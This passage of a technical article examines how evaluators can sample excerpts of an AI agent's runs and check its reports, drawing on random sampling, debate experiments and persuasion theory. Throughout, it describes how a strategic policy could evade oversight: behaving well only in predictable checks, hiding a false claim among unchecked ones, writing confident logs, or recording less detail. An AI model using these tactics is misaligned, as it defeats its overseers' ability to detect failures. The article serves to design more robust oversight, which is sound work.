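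A developer can reject a policy after seeing a single failure, but a reward model usually needs more than one to learn from. If 1% of excerpts show a failure and evaluators see 200 drawn at random, they will see two failures on average and have only about a 5% chance of seeing five or more. Random draws can still influence much more behaviour than they show, because a reward model that has learned to penalise a failure also penalises it in runs that no evaluator watches, as long as the failure is visible in the reward model's input.

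Researchers have tested random selection in reward learning and found that it reduces performance surprisingly little. In the 2017 experiments, it sometimes did better than selection by disagreement. But those experiments measured how fast a policy learned a task, not whether the policy had adapted to the selection rule.

### What a predictable rule gives away

If evaluators watch only the first minute of each run, they can't distinguish a policy that behaves well throughout from one that behaves well for a minute and badly afterwards, because both produce the same excerpts. The same problem arises with any rule that lets the policy predict which behaviour will stay hidden.

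Choosing excerpts at random doesn't help if the policy learns which ones will be shown before it acts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a number between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. In one version, an auditor checked four random rounds. When the company knew in advance which four, it reported honestly in those rounds and added 0.05 to its number in the others, and the auditor never caught it.

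When the auditor kept the draw secret, the simulated company used one of two other strategies. It either added 0.05 in every round or guessed the schedule and reported honestly only in the rounds it had guessed. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs. This is unsurprising, since the company had only a 1 in 495 chance of guessing all four rounds correctly. The simulated company had no payoffs and didn't learn, so the results illustrate the logic of secret draws but are weak evidence of how real companies behave.

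Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor that checks every round after it finds a suspicious gap. This didn't help when the company knew the dates of the initial checks, because those checks never found a gap. In another test, the company based its report on 100 people instead of 1,000. The auditor allows for more sampling error in a smaller group, so its tolerance rose from about 0.03 to 0.10, and it missed a bias of 0.05 even in the rounds it checked. A minimum sample size fixed this, but would also flag honest reports about small groups. An agent that decides how detailed its own logs are can similarly avoid detection by recording less detail.

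Drawing some excerpts at random preserves part of the guarantee. Suppose evaluators choose 150 of their 200 excerpts by a rule the policy can predict and draw the other 50 at random. In the worst case, the policy never fails in the predictable excerpts, so evaluators can see failures only in the random ones. If 1% of all excerpts show a failure, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, compared with 87% if all 200 were drawn at random.

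### Mixing targeted and random draws

The 150 predictable excerpts can still be worth watching if they show rare and important situations, such as road crossings. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, analyses this kind of mixture. If λ is the share of random draws, then for each draw

chance of selection = λ × (chance under random drawing) + (1 − λ) × (chance under the targeted rule)

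Every excerpt keeps at least λ times the chance it would have under random drawing. Inverse-probability weighting therefore never gives an excerpt more than 1/λ times the weight it would have in a plain random sample. Hesterberg shows that, for large samples, the variance of the estimate is then at most 1/λ times the variance under random drawing. With λ = 1/4, 200 mixed draws give an estimate at least as precise as 50 random ones.

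Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain 100,000 steps, of which 1,000 are crossings, and the robot fails at 100 steps, a rate of 0.1%. The mixed rule takes a quarter of its draws from all steps and the rest from crossings. The table gives the standard error of the estimated failure rate after 200 draws, in percentage points.

| Where the failures happen | Random draws | Mixed draws |
|---|---|---|
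| All at crossings | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Half at crossings, half on the pavement | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| All on the pavement | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The mixed rule is more precise only if more than about three quarters of the failures happen at crossings. Designers should plan for the last row, because a policy that has adapted to the rule will tend to fail where evaluators seldom look. Even then, the targeted draws may have helped by making the policy safer at crossings, where a failure does the most harm.

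Hesterberg gives an example in which a targeted rule estimates the chance of a 1-in-100 event with 37 times less variance than random drawing, but estimates an ordinary average from the same data with 1,433 times more. When he made 10% of the draws random, the squared error was 33 times smaller than with random drawing alone for the rare event and about 4 times larger for the average. With 50% random draws, it was 19 times smaller for the rare event and 1.2 times larger for the average. He generally sets λ, the share of random draws, between 0.1 and 0.5. His rare events don't change in response to the rule, but a strategic policy can. Against such a policy, the worst case depends entirely on λ, which is a reason to prefer the upper end of that range.

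In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mixture of random and uncertainty-based sampling. Asking people to label the items that an AI model is most likely to get wrong can be less precise than random sampling if the model's uncertainty scores are poor. Their method labels a first batch, estimates where the model makes large errors, and picks the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. On an election survey, census data and three sets of texts, the chosen mixture was essentially never less precise than either rule alone.

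This method would need changes before designers could use it on a strategic policy. The policy might behave well during the first batch and differently later, so the program would learn the wrong mixture. Li and colleagues also recommend combining each excerpt's chances under the targeted rule and random drawing by multiplying powers of them instead of adding them, because this was more precise in their tests. If the targeted rule makes an excerpt 10,000 times less likely than random drawing would, and random drawing has a weight of 1/4, multiplication leaves the excerpt about 1,000 times less likely, whereas addition makes it at most 4 times less likely. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) adds the chances to keep each item's chance above a known minimum.

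The scores used to select the targeted draws should come from something the policy can't influence, such as collisions counted in a simulator or people's ratings of how critical a situation is. If the scores come from the policy's own Q-values, the targeted draws may all be wasted, but the random ones will still be useful.

For training a reward model, the main benefit of a minimum chance of selection is that evaluators will eventually see every kind of behaviour in the recordings. Nobody seems to have tested such a mixture in reward learning against a strategic policy. The closest evidence concerns a drawback of mixing, as QPA performed worse when some of its queries came from older runs.

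### Selectors with opposite interests

Designers can also let interested parties choose the excerpts, provided that their interests conflict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They tested a version without words, using images of handwritten digits:

1. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise digits from six random pixels that weren't black. It was right 59.4% of the time, and they didn't train it any further.
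2. Two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one.
3. The players took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six.
4. The judge chose whichever of the two claimed digits fitted the pixels better.

The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time.

These comparisons overstate debate's advantage, because the judge had ten options when it saw random pixels but only two in the debate. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit, and won if the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Opposed selection alone therefore improved accuracy by about 15 points with six pixels and 12 with four, and forcing the liar to commit to one claim accounts for the rest. The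 15-point improvement is still impressive, because the liar chose half of the pixels.

Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. The players could reveal only pixels that weren't black, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a black spot where an 8 would have been white. Someone criticising an agent's log would likewise need a way to show that a step is missing, such as checking whether a customer was eligible for a refund.

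The players in this experiment were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. The result shows that honesty usually wins under nearly perfect play, but it leaves open whether training would produce such players. Irving and colleagues also tried a game with human players and photos of cats and dogs. They found it extremely hard to lie, but they played only informally.

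According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Vojtěch Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) constructs a dataset in which a judge who sees one feature from each side can always identify the right class, although no single feature carries any information about the class. A judge's high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that any excerpt is informative by itself.

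Two opposing systems can also find the one step in a long run that a judge needs to see. Suppose one system reports the result of a 1,000-step calculation and the intermediate result after 500 steps. The other says which half contains a mistake, and the first then reports the result at the middle of that half. After about ten rounds, they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step, which the judge checks. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the calculation involves no randomness. It also requires an opponent that can recognise the mistake.

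### Debate as a source of training labels

Experiments with text debates have had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly, unless the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Evaluators who see only excerpts also lack information, because they haven't seen the rest of the trajectory.

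In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters quoted from a story that the judge couldn't read, and debate made judges more accurate. Two earlier studies with debates of one or two turns had found no significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists possible reasons for the difference: the 2023 debates were longer, and the judges couldn't read the story but could question the debaters. It also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against each other.

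*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the test closest to reward learning. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem and the answer. In one condition the strong model also defended its answer, and in the other a critic could agree or disagree with it.

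The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. Judges improved by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Their rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for it. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself after reading the critique. This may explain why the critic didn't help in those pairs, but with only five pairs the explanation is tentative.

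Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provides most of the benefit and takes less work. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy on the labels, and their problems had answers that a program could check. Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that a reward model could learn to predict how people judge debates, so that people would have to judge only some of them, but they didn't test this.

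### How to reward the selectors

The judge in a debate decides who wins, but designers may also want a selector that keeps its excerpts short without leaving out anything important. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of someone deciding whether to replace old software:

| Outcome | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
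| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

On average the old software is worth 7.6 and the new one 7.45, so it's better to keep the old one. If a summary combines minor and major failures, and the reader assumes that both are equally common, the old software appears to be worth 7.1 and the new one 7.8, so the reader switches. Combining the top two outcomes instead would do no harm.

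Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward scheme can make a single selector provide the right amount of detail in every case. Sometimes the reader needs no detail, so the shortest summary has to earn the highest reward. But the reader can't distinguish these cases from ones where the summary conceals something, so the selector can always provide the shortest summary and earn that reward.

Two selectors solve the problem. The first provides a summary, and the second may add detail to it. Each summary has a simplicity score between 0 and 1, which we can call S₁ and S₂. The first selector's reward is

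2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the added detail changes the reader's decision

and the second selector's reward is the negative of this. Suppose S₁ = 0.8. If the second selector repeats the summary, it gets −0.8. If it adds detail that lowers the score to 0.5 without changing the decision, it gets −1.1, so pointless detail doesn't pay. If the same detail changes the decision, it gets 2.9. The first selector therefore does best with the simplest summary that no added detail could overturn, and the second then has nothing to add.

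The proof assumes that both selectors have the same information, know how the reader decides and care only about the reward. The basic version also assumes that they can't misstate the probabilities. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits and with tests for computer code, the selectors learn or are told to show a weaker judge only what it needs. The experiments test the selectors but not what a reward model would learn from the judge's decisions.

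Opposed selection also reduces precision. In the earlier example of two advocates whose observations have fixed weights, one advocate discloses every observation above the resulting average and the other discloses every observation below it. The average is correct, but a formula by Cao and Sun for large samples implies that the receiver's estimate has a variance of 5.44, compared with 4 under full disclosure, for the same number of observations. Designers who can record and sample everything can avoid this loss.

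### Which claims to check

Evaluators who have time to check only part of an agent's report need a rule for choosing which part. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who knows two facts and a listener who can check only one. The speaker always wants the listener to accept a request, while the listener wants to accept it only if the two facts justify it. The listener sets a rule for which fact to check after each claim, and the speaker then makes the claim most likely to succeed.

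Suppose a developer says that a robot is safe both at crossings and on ramps, and the evaluator can test only one of these. Whichever test the evaluator chooses, a robot that is safe only in that respect will pass. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, under any rule, the following chances add up to at least 1:

- the chance of rejecting a robot that is safe in both respects
- the chance of accepting a robot that is unsafe only at crossings
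- the chance of accepting a robot that is unsafe only on ramps

If the evaluator always tests crossings, these chances are 0, 0 and 1. If the evaluator tosses a coin, they are 0, ½ and ½. Both sets add up to 1, so the coin makes no difference for a finished robot that is equally likely to have either fault. The coin does matter during training, because a policy can neglect ramps without risk if evaluators only test crossings.

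In other cases, tossing a coin reduces errors even when the speaker can't change the facts. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses gave different times for a crime, and the judge can question only one of them. Each witness is equally likely to have given any of ten times. The lawyer has to state both times, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which witness to question. If the witnesses actually agree, the lawyer has to lie about at least one of them, and the judge catches the lie half the time. The judge is wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule without a coin, because the judge learns almost nothing from one witness's time about whether the two agree.

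A predictable rule can also be the best one. Suppose a robot has two test scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wants to accept the robot if its scores average at least 0.5. If the developer reports both scores and the evaluator checks one at random, the evaluator is wrong 25% of the time. If the evaluator lets the developer pick which score to show, but compensates by accepting only scores of at least ⅔, the error rate falls to 17%, and no rule does better.

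But that result assumes the scores are fixed. If a designer used the same rule in training, a policy could pass with ⅔ on one test and 0 on the other, for an average of ⅓. A rule that is ideal for judging finished policies can therefore work poorly in training.

With two facts, the best rule needs no randomization beyond a fair coin flip, and it is wrong at most a third of the time. The listener has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the claim, so the speaker can expect the listener to follow it even without a binding commitment. These results assume that checks always reveal the truth, and nobody seems to have tested such rules in reward learning.

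An agent should commit to all the claims in its report before the evaluator draws the ones to check. For agents' reports, this order is the easiest part to apply. If one of 20 claims is false and the evaluator checks five at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. If the agent knows which five will be checked before it writes the report, it can put the false claim among the other 15.

### Evaluators who choose what to look at

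Evaluators can also follow up on anything that seems suspicious, as Wan and colleagues' AI judge does with screenshots. Judges in debates can ask questions, but Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of this on accuracy in preliminary runs and left questions out of their main tests.

An evaluator who can run the agent can add to the existing recordings. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) considers an auditor who can make a limited number of extra runs. The auditor aims these runs at situations that the agent often encounters but the logs rarely contain, then combines them with the logs to estimate how well the agent performs. The extra runs can fill gaps in the logs that weighting can't. The basic design assumes that the auditor already knows how the environment behaves and how often the agent reaches each situation, but a real auditor would have to estimate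 both. The agent must also be unable to tell the extra runs from ordinary ones, or it could behave differently in them.

An evaluator's own choices about what to inspect can also become predictable, especially if the same AI judge assesses thousands of runs during training. If the judge opens screenshots only where the log seems doubtful, training may favour a policy that writes confident logs. Designers could keep this tactic from always working by making the judge also open a few screenshots at random.

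Suppose each run has 300 steps, and the judge opens five random screenshots per run in addition to those it chooses. If the agent does something wrong in one step of every run and hides it in the log, the judge has a 1.7% chance of seeing it in a given run. Over 200 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 97%. A few random screenshots per run are therefore enough to expose repeated misbehavior, but they will probably miss something the agent does only once.
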